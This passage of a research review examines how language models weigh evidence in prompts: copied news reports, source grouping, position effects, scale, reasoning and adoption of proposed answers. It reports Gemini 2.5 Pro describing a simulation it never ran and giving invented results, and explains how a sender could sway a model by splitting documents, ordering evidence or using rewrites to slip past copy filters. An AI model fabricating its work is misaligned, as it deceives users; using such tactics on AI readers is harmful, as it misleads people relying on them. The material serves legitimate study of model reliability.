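Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every case. Their answers had already been right, so following the rule introduced its error. Haiku also followed it in most cases. This made its answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were strongly dependent, the only case where the rule was more accurate than Haiku's own answers.

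With independent reports, Luna's answers improved even though it matched the rule in only 165 of 744 cases. In 164 of those 165, the rule's answer was the prior. Luna had been so far off that even this rule would have been an improvement, and the instruction moved its answers partway in the right direction. A designer who checked only whether the models followed the instruction would have ranked Opus and Sol first and Luna last, even though Luna's answers improved most and theirs least.

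The comparison also works when nobody knows the exact posterior, as long as the designer has cases with known outcomes. Let q be the model's answer, b the exact posterior, and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For any given case,

average of (q − Y)² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The term b(1 − b) is the same with and without the instruction, so it cancels when one squared error is subtracted from the other. The designer can therefore compare squared errors measured against the outcomes, though this takes more cases because outcomes are noisy. Shao and colleagues recommend adopting the instruction only if the whole confidence interval for the gain lies above a margin that covers the cost of the extra text. By this rule, Luna should get the instruction only when the reports are independent, since its other three intervals include zero. The comparison takes 5,952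 requests per model on their full set of cases and must be repeated if the prompt changes.

The study's preregistered tests concerned other questions, so the pattern of gains needs confirmation on new cases. But the explanation is convincing for Opus and Sol, because their losses matched the rule's own error, which the researchers could calculate without running any model.

They also tried a gentler note, which said that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source add whatever the process implies, and that the model should neither overcount nor undercount. The note did almost no harm to any commercial model, but at full dependence Haiku gained only 0.003 from it, a tenth of its gain from the strict rule. A designer who doesn't know which model will receive the message could use the note safely but shouldn't expect much from it.

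Even a mild statement about sources may weaken the effect of evidence that isn't a copy. According to Shao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such statements reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which is 0.01 to 0.03 in probability for a belief near 0.5.

### When nothing in the prompt identifies the copies

In ordinary use, nobody tells the model how its evidence arose, so it has to infer from the text whether three reports come from three investigations or one. If it gets this wrong, it can double count the evidence even if its arithmetic is perfect. Assuming that the model knows where the reports came from is another form of the assumption that the receiver knows the scheme.

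Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles published between 2017 and 2019 and linked 18.9 percent to a near-copy in another outlet. In a labeled sample, most links came from agency stories, papers with the same owner or licensed content. The true share is probably higher, because many matching articles were not among the 200,000.

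They then tested how copies affect four models: Llama 3.2 3B and phi4, which are small enough to run locally, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to say whether a claim about an invented person was true, after reading reports from invented outlets. All 80 claims in the main comparison were false, but the models had no way to tell, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The relevant benchmark is therefore how often a model accepts the claim after one report, since copies should not change that. The models accepted these shares of the false claims:

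| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
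| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

Three copies had a large effect on the two small models. Flash already believed almost any single report, so copies could add little. The rise for Pro was not statistically significant.

Some increase could be reasonable, since each outlet chose to print the story and an editor may have checked it first, so a reprint might add a little evidence. But this doesn't justify the results for Llama and phi4, whose acceptance barely changed when a note said that all the reports were reprints of one agency story. The shares also don't measure how much belief changed. If a model's belief in many claims is just below the point where its answer switches from "false" to "true", a small increase can change its answer on many of them.

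Pro gave no extra weight to identical copies of a report, but it did give extra weight to reworded ones. It accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently, compared with 76 percent when they were identical. Different wording is reasonable evidence of separate reporting when writers have to do their own rewording, but poor evidence when a sender can have a language model produce the three versions in seconds.

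The note about a shared source should have made Pro respond as it did to one report, but Pro accepted none of the claims, including the true ones. Metales and colleagues conclude that Pro treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources. That helps a designer who wants to keep lies out, but a sender could also use such a note to discredit an accurate story. A table listing the original source of each report, with no instruction, had much the same effect on Pro. The table also lowered Llama's acceptance of copies to 0.42 and Flash's to 0.49, but had no effect on phi4.

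Repeating information from a less credible source can also reverse a model's preference for a more credible one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found this in *Whose Facts Win?* when they gave 13 open models two conflicting descriptions of a fictional entity, such as a person or building, each attributed to a different source. Without repetition, most of the models favored governments over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media accounts.

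Double counting would explain this. Suppose a receiver gives a government record a likelihood ratio of 4 and a social media post a ratio of 2. The record should outweigh the post, but three copies of the post, counted as independent evidence, have a combined ratio of 8. Schuster and colleagues trained models to resist repetition, which reduced its effect by up to 79.2 percent while preserving at least 72.5 percent of the original source preferences. Only someone who can change a model's weights can use this method.

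### Recognizing a shared source without allowing for it

A model may identify two reports as related and still count both as separate evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with publications from medical trials. A single trial often leads to several papers, which can add useful detail without adding another independent study.

One case concerned the claim that the drug erenumab makes migraines less frequent. The model started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. In some conversations, the researchers then gave it two more papers, a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial called ARISE, and asked which was independent. In others, they gave it only one of the two and asked it to assess the evidence as a whole, including whether the new paper was independent corroboration.

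OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten conversations of the first type. It also marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five conversations that included it. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney disease treatment. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, also showed the gap in some cases.

The evidence is weaker than the number of conversations suggests, because repeating the same prompt five times shows only that the answer is stable. The direct question was also easier, since the model saw both papers side by side and knew that one was independent. The model marked papers as corroboration rather than giving probabilities, so the study doesn't show how much the extra paper changed its belief. But it shows that a designer can't rule out double counting by asking a model whether two reports share a source.

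In two later cases, GPT-5.5 gave the related paper too much weight in four of five conversations. It stopped doing so when the researchers labeled every report with its trial and told it to combine evidence by trial, and it still gave weight to the independent trial. The labels and instruction worked better than the note that made Gemini Pro reject everything, perhaps because the instruction specified what to do with the related reports. The other models gave mixed results.

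### Removing copies before the model reads them

A designer who controls the prompt can remove the copies first instead of relying on the model's judgment. Metales and colleagues tried this in a simulated stream of news in which each lie came with ten copies. A program grouped reports with similar text into chains, and the model received one report from each chain. The share of copied lies that the four models accepted fell by between 10 and 24 percentage points, while the share of truths they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. Flash improved the least, because it usually accepted a claim after one report.

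Counting the chains with a program instead of a model worked badly. The program recognized a lightly edited copy 92 percent of the time, so its chance of missing at least one of ten copies was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent. It counted a missed copy as a second source, so a rule that accepted any claim with two sources let in 57 percent of the copied lies. Sending more copies would have raised that share.

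The program also failed to link any of 600 articles that language models had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore added a second test, which measures the share of names, numbers and quotations in a report that are missing from an earlier one. Rewriting usually preserves these details, while a second reporter tends to add new ones. The test caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

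When the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and filtered them with both tests, the share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from about 60 percent to 9 percent for copies and 14 percent for rewrites. When the rewriter also invented new details, phi4 accepted 34 percent. The filter caught only 17 percent of articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists add material of their own. It cannot catch two outlets that agree to publish the same lie without copying each other.

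Grouping evidence wrongly can matter as much as the evidence itself. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested this on four open models of 4 to 8 billion weights. They presented the same four 40-word passages, all supporting one side of a question and in the same order, either as one record or as four. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to two opposite answers.

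When all four passages came from one document, splitting them into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. When the passages came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The effect kept its direction when both versions had the same number of records, some of them empty, and text of exactly the same length.

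These effects are large for a change in presentation. A Bayesian would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 to move 25 points, from 0.40 to 0.65. A model may reasonably guess that four separate records have separate origins, but a sender who knows this can make a claim look better supported than it is by splitting one document into several. An honest designer who combines too many records into one may cause the model to underestimate the real support for a claim.

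Liu and colleagues recommend combining everything from one source into a single record and removing the repeated content. Unlike the instruction to use only the earliest report, this keeps what later reports add. The reports must still be grouped correctly by source, and Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always do this from the text, because the same words can come from one source or from several. An information designer can usually group messages better than a filter can, because whoever produced the messages knows which of them share a source and can group them before they reach the model.

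## Many examples and the order of evidence

After a designer has removed the copies, a long prompt may still contain dozens of distinct items of evidence, such as customer reviews or test results. For a Bayesian, independent items add up in log-odds, so their order should not matter. If every item has the same likelihood ratio, each one also moves the log-odds by the same amount, however many came before it. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, because an equal step in log-odds is a small step in probability near 0 or 1 and a large one near 0.5. With a prior of 0.02 and a likelihood ratio of 1.5 per item, a Bayesian's belief rises like this:

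| Items | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Every item changed the receiver's log-odds by the same amount. A designer who watched only the probability might think that the first few items had no effect and that the receiver's belief then changed suddenly.

### How examples accumulate

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured this curve in Llama-3.1-8B. They put up to 128 examples in the prompt. Each example asked whether the model would say a certain statement and gave the answer of the same persona, such as a moral nihilist. They then asked a new question and measured the token probability of that persona's answer. These examples are evidence about which character is speaking, so the experiment shows how the weights in a mixture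 of personas change, not how the model judges a claim about the world.

Their model of the result is

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the prior log-odds, γ sets the strength of the examples and α sets how quickly their effect declines. The formula follows from assuming that the nth example adds an amount proportional to n^(−α), since these amounts sum to roughly a constant times N^(1−α). When α is 0, every example counts equally, as Bayes' rule requires for independent evidence.

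Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The belief starts at 0.018 and reaches 0.5 after 16 examples and 0.98 after 64. Without the discount, it would reach those levels after 4 and 8, so a designer who assumed a constant rate would send far too few examples.

Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations, along a direction associated with the persona. In their account, steering changes the prior, and the full formula is

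log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect per unit. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more probable one:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the example above, steering that adds 1 to the log-odds would lower this number from 16 to 9, and steering that subtracts 1 would raise it to 25. According to the formula, steering shifts the S-shaped curve sideways, and near the crossing point a small change in either the steering or the number of examples can flip the answer.

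Both predictions held for moderate steering. Across five personas, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fit. Two other small models gave similar results, as did the 70-billion-weight version of Llama, which needed only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science. The predictions failed under very strong steering, which pushed the probabilities toward 0.5.

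These correlations are an easier test than they look, because most of the variation comes from probabilities that go from near 0 to near 1. A formula can correlate well with the data and still be several percentage points off around 0.5, where a designer often needs accuracy. The researchers also fitted the formula to averages over many sets of examples, and tested it on held-out steering strengths, not on longer prompts.

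The discount isn't necessarily an error, since a receiver that suspects the examples share a source should also give later ones less weight. Because every example pointed to the same persona, we can't tell from the total which examples lost their effect. A model that gives little weight to the hundredth example could produce much the same curve as one that has forgotten the first fifty.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, use a constant discount instead. Their law assumes a Bayesian who is unsure which of several tasks the examples come from, and counts each example as K updates. For two tasks, with prior probabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ and with P₁ and P₂ as the probabilities they give each example, the log-odds after n examples are

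log(ρ₁/ρ₂) + K·n·log(P₁/P₂)

If K is 0.5, for instance, 20 examples count as 10. The predicted probability of the next example is the average of P₁ and P₂, weighted by the current belief in each task.

Arora and colleagues tested the law on small models they trained from scratch on text from five artificial sources. When they fitted whole curves, their law and three alternatives, including a power law, all had average errors of about 2.7 to 2.8 percent. When they fitted only the first 5 percent of each curve and predicted the rest, their law had an error of 4.9 percent, compared with 6.2 to 11.4 percent for the others. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be, because the training text drew equally on the five sources.

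We can't tell from these toy models which discount a commercial model follows. The close fits do show that several formulas can describe the same measurements but predict different results for longer prompts, so a designer who plans to send 50 items should test the receiver with 50.

### What a belief says and how much evidence it is worth

As with the coin flips, two receivers can give the same answer but hold it more or less firmly. Suppose each is estimating how often a source is right, and starts out considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. One has seen the source be right in 1 of 2 reports, the other in 20 of 40. By the formula for coin flips, (h + 1)/(t + 2), both give a probability of 0.5 that the next report will be right. The source then gets three reports in a row right:

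- The first receiver moves to (1 + 3 + 1)/(2 + 3 + 2) = 5/7, or 0.71.
- The second moves to (20 + 3 + 1)/(40 + 3 + 2) = 24/45, or 0.53.

If a receiver follows the source's advice only when its prediction is above 0.6, the three reports persuade the first receiver but not the second. In this beta-binomial model, the receiver's belief about the rate is a beta distribution with parameters h + 1 and t − h + 1. The ratio of the parameters determines the prediction, and their sum determines how slowly the prediction changes with new evidence.

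The prosecutor doesn't face this problem because his judge is choosing between two states and knows how probable each message is in both. Any two Bayesian judges with a belief of 0.5 will therefore respond to a message in the same way. The amount of evidence behind a belief matters when the receiver has to learn a rate, as Lin's recruiter does when she judges a professor by his track record.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure the weight, they gave models coin flips with different proportions of heads, π, followed by m new flips with a proportion κ. They then fitted

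new answer = c + aπ + Sκ

and calculated the weight as m × a/S. For a Bayesian with an even prior who sees 64 flips and then 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64. A model that squeezes all its answers toward 0.5 shrinks a and S equally, which leaves the weight unchanged.

The researchers presented the first 64 flips either as a written-out record or as a summary giving the number of heads and tails. The two contain the same information about the coin. Nine open models, asked directly for the probability of heads on the next toss, treated them as worth this many new flips:

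| Model | Record of 64 flips | Summary of 64 flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian** | **64** | **64** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 |

Most of the models gave up their old belief too easily, while Qwen3.8-27B held on to a summary too long. The wording of the question also mattered. When Li and colleagues asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, which a Bayesian would answer from the same belief, Qwen3.5-397B gave the summary as much weight as 9 flips, and Qwen3.8-27B gave it as much as 151.

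Li and colleagues propose that the models don't keep a running count of the evidence, but re-estimate the count from the text each time they answer. In a further test, three of the models reasoned before answering and wrote down the counts. They then gave the 64 flips a weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw the record or the summary. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, though Opus always reasons first. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

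The distinction also qualifies the idea that steering changes a prior. Bigelow and colleagues kept their steering vector in place while the model read the evidence. Li and colleagues instead added a vector briefly at the end of a record. This changed the answer, but in Llama-3.1-8B sixteen new flips removed at least 88 percent of the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. Qwen3.8-27B kept the change about as well as it kept a belief based on real flips, so two models can give the same answer after steering but differ in how much new evidence changes it.

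A probability stated in the prompt can have the opposite problem, which is that new evidence may not change it. When the prompt told the models to assume a certain probability of heads and then asked for the expected count, none of them revised the probability after sixteen new flips. Four did when asked about the next toss instead. A designer who states a prior because the model has no single prior of its own should therefore check that the model still updates on evidence. A judge told to assume that the probability of guilt is 0.3 may stay at 0.3 whatever the investigation finds.

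### Which positions count most

The coin in Gupta and colleagues' experiment changed its bias halfway through, so a model that favored recent flips might have been tracking the change. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, used a task that rules this out. They showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn, then asked which of two target letters had appeared more often, so every target letter counted equally wherever it appeared. In the standard version, 22 of the 40 letters were one target and 18 were the other.

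When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most influence on the answer. The first letters had a little, and those in the middle had hardly any. On average, the models did no better than a constant answer of 0.5, except in the two conditions where one letter was most clearly ahead. They did worse on longer sequences, even though the difference between the letter counts was larger. When the models reasoned first, all the letters had nearly equal influence.

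Practice with feedback didn't improve the direct answers. Over ten games in one conversation, the last letter came to influence the answers more, even though the models were told after each game whether they had been right. The models became more confident but gave the correct answer a lower probability.

None of the models uses more than 12 billion weights per token, so larger models may do better. The letters also arrived in separate turns, with the reply "WAIT" inserted after each, and putting them all in one prompt could produce a different curve.

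Other studies suggest that recency effects are common but vary in strength and shape. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), GPT and Gemini models chose repeatedly between two options and mostly followed the latest payoff, almost ignoring earlier ones. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) finds that some models favor early text and others late text when they retrieve a repeated pattern. Not every study finds that models use information in the middle of long prompts less well. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to how much of the model's maximum input length the text fills.

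The timing of the question may matter as well. People's judgments show different order effects depending on whether they update as the evidence arrives or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that many models depart from the human pattern, and that newer models have stronger position biases than older ones. A designer therefore can't rely on order effects measured in people or in an older version of the model.

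### How to measure position weights

The designer can estimate the curve by showing the model the same kinds of evidence in many different orders:

1. Choose items of roughly equal strength about one claim. Code each as +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it is irrelevant.
2. Shuffle them into a few hundred random orders. Give each order to the model in a fresh conversation, with the question worded and placed as it will be in use.
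3. Record the log-odds, y, that the model gives the claim each time.
4. Fit y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T, where x₁ is the code of the item in the first position, x₂ the code of the second, and so on up to the last position, T.

Each w is then the weight of one position. For a Bayesian, every weight equals the log likelihood ratio of one supporting item. Xue and colleagues used up to 200 sequences for each model and condition, and added a small penalty on the squared weights to limit the effect of noise.

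Shuffling a single set of items isn't enough to find the whole curve. If every order contains 12 supporting and 8 opposing items, the codes always add up to 4. Raising every weight by the same amount then has the same effect as raising b, so we can estimate how the weights differ between positions but not their overall level. Xue and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random which target letter would be more common. A designer can also avoid it by mixing sets that favor the claim with sets that oppose it.

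Suppose a judge with a prior of 0.5 will read four reports, two for guilt and two against, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in its direction. The measured weights of the four positions are 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 times the correct weight. A Bayesian would end at 0.5 in any order, but this judge's belief depends on where the reports for guilt appear:

| Positions of the reports for guilt | Judge's belief |
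|---|---|
| First and last | 0.70 |
| Third and last | 0.64 |
| First and second | 0.36 |
| Second and third | 0.30 |

When the evidence is evenly balanced, either the prosecutor or the defense lawyer can get the verdict they want by controlling its order. With these weights, one opposing report at the end cancels three supporting reports before it. A sender therefore has the most effect by putting the best item last and the unfavorable ones where the weights are lowest.

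A designer who wants the evidence to count fairly, but can't average over several orders, can use fewer items or choose an order in which the weights for each side balance. Balancing the weights requires measuring the curve at the prompt's final length, because adding an item at the end moves all the earlier ones further from the end.

The fitted curve assumes that each item contributes separately, but some items depend on others. A retraction, for instance, makes sense only after the report it retracts, so shuffling the two changes their meaning. The designer should keep such pairs in their natural order and, before relying on the fitted weights, check that they predict the model's answers when the items appear in new orders.

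## Whether size, reasoning and training make updates more Bayesian

Many of the models that double-counted copies or ignored the middle of a list were small or had to answer immediately. Larger models, models that reason first and models with special training may follow Bayes' rule more closely. If they do, a designer could calculate a message's effect on them instead of measuring it.

### Larger models

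*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tests whether updating improves with size. It compares the probabilities a model gives two rival claims, c₁ and c₂, before and after a piece of evidence x:

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two updates over all cases. In one case, the claims name Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as the speaker's favorite author, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The researchers took the probabilities from the models' token probabilities, with a separate run for each, and collected 6,460 cases in ten categories. They tested pretrained models from five families. This table compares a smaller and a larger model from each:

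| Family | Weights (billions) | Coefficient | Slope of observed on expected updates | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
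| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of weights. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. Longer pretraining seemed to help the Pythia models, but that trend was not statistically significant.

The slope matters more to a designer because the coefficient ignores the size of the updates. A Bayesian has a slope of 1, and none of the models in the table reached 0.5. If the judge had the highest slope, 0.48, the prosecutor would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.8 to raise her belief from 0.3 to 0.5, instead of the 2.3 needed for a Bayesian judge. In the GPT-2 family, the larger model had the higher coefficient but the lower slope.

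The slopes may understate how much the models updated. The expected update depends on the probability of a whole sentence, which reflects its wording as well as its meaning. Random error in the expected updates flattens the fitted line, even for a model that updates correctly. The slopes were lowest where the evidence sentences were least probable, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

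The researchers also tried averaging the squared differences between the expected and observed updates, but a model that gives every possible text the same probability gets a perfect score because both updates are always zero. The researchers suspect that a similar flaw explains why Fluri and colleagues found in 2023 that Bayesian consistency did not improve from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A designer therefore needs to know the correlation and the slope, as well as the error near the probability at which the receiver changes its action.

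The trend with size is convincing for the models tested, but none had more than 15 billion parameters or any post-training. A designer therefore can't use it to predict how a current commercial model will update.

### Reasoning when the prompt gives the probabilities

Evidence about reasoning is easier to interpret because researchers can turn reasoning on and off in the same model. Filbry and colleagues did this with three open models released in 2026. In ProteinWorld, each test describes eight invented proteins, their hidden attributes and six experiments that measure those attributes. The prompt gives the prior and every probability distribution, so a model can work out the posterior but can't recall it from training.

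In a smaller example of the calculation, four proteins each start with a probability of 0.25, and an experiment returns −1.466. Results for each protein follow a normal distribution with a known mean and variance. The density at −1.466 is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two. The likelihood ratio of Xylocorein to Nebulase is therefore about 29, which gives posteriors of 0.967 and 0.033.

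Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B assigned the proteins probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked them correctly but updated as if the likelihood ratio were 1.8. With reasoning, it calculated each density, applied Bayes' rule and got the exact answer.

The full tests showed the same pattern when the posterior had a simple formula. With reasoning, the models stayed close to the exact posterior however many experiments they had seen. Without reasoning, the probability they gave the true protein ended at least 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. This comparison measures the choice of experiments as well as updating, because a model with the wrong beliefs also picks less useful experiments.

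When models reasoned, the remaining errors were arithmetic slips and unfinished calculations. Models often reached the right answer and then rechecked it for thousands of tokens, and some ran out of tokens before giving probabilities that added up to 1. A designer therefore needs to know the receiver's token limit as well as whether it reasons.

In the other test, a game of twenty questions about animals, the models had to estimate the likelihoods themselves. Filbry and colleagues asked a model how likely each answer was for each animal, and combined those probabilities by Bayes' rule. They compared the result with the model's judgment of how well each animal fitted the whole game. Reasoning reduced the gap for all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The task is still easier than weighing a forensic report, because a question like "Does it swim?"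 has an obvious answer for most animals.

Xue and colleagues copied each letter-counting conversation after the last letter, then had the model answer directly in one copy and reason first in the other. Reasoning improved the answers at every sequence length and every margin between the two letters. But when the models gave their final answers, their attention, which controls how much they draw on earlier tokens, was still concentrated on the first and last letters.

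In the researchers' examples, the models went back through the letters and wrote down counts, and some of their final attention went to those counts. Reasoning therefore seems to produce a total that the model did not already have. But the examples were chosen as illustrations, and attention alone doesn't show what caused an answer. The researchers suggest supplying correct counts, or corrupting the written ones, to see whether the answers change.

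The number of reasoning tokens grew with the number of letters and depended much less on how close the counts were. Long lists are therefore more likely to reach a token limit, even if the evidence is lopsided. A designer who already knows the totals can put them in the prompt.

### When the posterior has no simple formula

A harder version of ProteinWorld makes the attributes depend on each other, so the likelihood of a result y is an average over all the hidden attributes a:

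P(y | protein) = ∫ P(y | a) P(a | protein) da

No simple formula gives this average, but a program can estimate it by drawing many random values of a. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro such a problem, with four proteins and the results of two experiments. In one run, they told it not to simulate, and in another they let it run Python code:

| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
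|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini identified simulation as the right method. It couldn't run a simulation, but it described running one and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it used average values instead of the full distributions and ruled out two proteins with a combined probability of 0.42. With code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples, and every probability was within 0.015 of the reference.

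Filbry and colleagues measured such errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p × log(p/q) over the hypotheses, where p is the reference probability and q is the model's. To avoid dividing by zero, they treated any q below one in a million as one in a million. By this measure, the answer with two zeros is worse than the invented simulation, with a divergence of about 4.9 against 1.1, even though only the answer with two zeros ranks the most probable protein first. A Bayesian can never raise a probability of zero, so if more evidence is coming, ruling out a hypothesis that is still possible makes later updates wrong too. If the receiver only has to name the most probable protein now, the invented simulation is worse.

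Gemma 4 31B detected that it couldn't run code and approximated the answer instead, so not every model invents results. But a mention of a simulation in a model's reasoning text doesn't prove that the model ran one. The log of its tool calls would show a designer whether it did.

### Reasoning about open questions

On many questions, nobody can supply the likelihoods. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested how beliefs change as models reason about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each stage from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted

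change in belief = c + M × earlier belief

where M is the Martingale Score. If the martingale property holds, M is zero. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise compared with those that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

The tests covered six models and three kinds of prompt. When the models wrote out their steps, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Each score measures the effect of a single step, so with a score of 0.103 at each of five steps, beliefs that started at 0.4 and 0.6 would end 0.33 apart instead of 0.20.

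Instructions to think critically barely helped, lowering the average score from 0.075 with no instructions to 0.072. Debate between two copies of a model seemed to help with forecasts, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. It did not help much with papers, where 11 of 18 were significantly positive.

These scores depend on how well GPT-4o could read a belief from a text. Random reading errors don't explain the positive scores, because a first reading that is too high by chance makes the belief appear to fall later, which lowers the score. Some positive scores might instead arise because models word their first sentences cautiously. Suppose a model believes one claim with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2 throughout, but its first sentences sound like 0.7 and 0.3. Its beliefs will appear to become more extreme, and M will be 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. However, scores further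 from zero went with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that at least some of the entrenchment is real. He et al. did not find this link for papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

Training a model to reason may reduce the problem. On forecasts and opinions, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored about half as high on average as DeepSeek V3, and lower under every prompt. But these are only two models, both from before the current generation, and He and colleagues did not study reasoning training systematically.

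### Giving up a prior when someone proposes an answer

Suppose a model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what models do with proposed answers like this one. They describe the result as

log of final odds = w × log of prior odds + effect of the message

The odds compare two possible answers. The weight on the model's earlier opinion, w, is the exponent on the prior odds in Grether's rule, so a Bayesian has w = 1.

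Kawada and Kellis estimated w from the probabilities that nine open models gave to answers before and after being shown a proposal. Their estimates ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. Suppose a model initially gives 127 nine times the probability of 137, and the calculator's report has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of 137. A Bayesian would still prefer 127, at odds of 9/4. With w = 0.4, the prior odds are raised to the power 0.4, so the odds for 127 fall to 9^0.4 / 4, or about 0.6, and the model switches to 137, the wrong answer.

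All nine models had a lower w when the proposal came from a tool than when it came from a user. Larger models did not always keep more of their prior. When the proposal came from a user, w rose from 0.30 to 0.44 between the 4- and 32-billion-weight Qwen3 models, but it was nearly the same for a small and a large Gemma 4 (0.60 and 0.61). Two Llama models, each with 70 billion weights, had values of 0.65 and 0.85. A designer can therefore infer little from a model's size alone about how readily it will give up its prior.

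A more capable model also doesn't always benefit from more information. Kawada and Kellis gave models wrong answers that were close to the right ones. On problems the models almost never solved alone, seeing one of these answers raised accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 percent, presumably because it gave them a useful starting point. On easier problems, it cut accuracy from 76.3 to 22.4 percent.

The models also adopted answers they could recognize as invalid. In separate trials, Kawada and Kellis asked twelve models to check a proposed answer and to solve the original problem after seeing it. One set of logic puzzles required choosing true or false values that together satisfied every condition. When a model rejected an invalid combination while checking it, the same model still adopted that combination while solving the puzzle 93 to 100 percent of the time. On science problems, the highest adoption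 rate was 99.4 percent. Longer deliberation reduced adoption in only one model, which was already using its own checks.

A model may therefore say that a message is false and still be influenced by it. For example, the prosecutor's judge may call a report unreliable in one conversation but convict on it in another. A designer can require the model to test each proposed answer before using it, but then has to confirm that the final action follows the test result.

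### Whether these findings conflict

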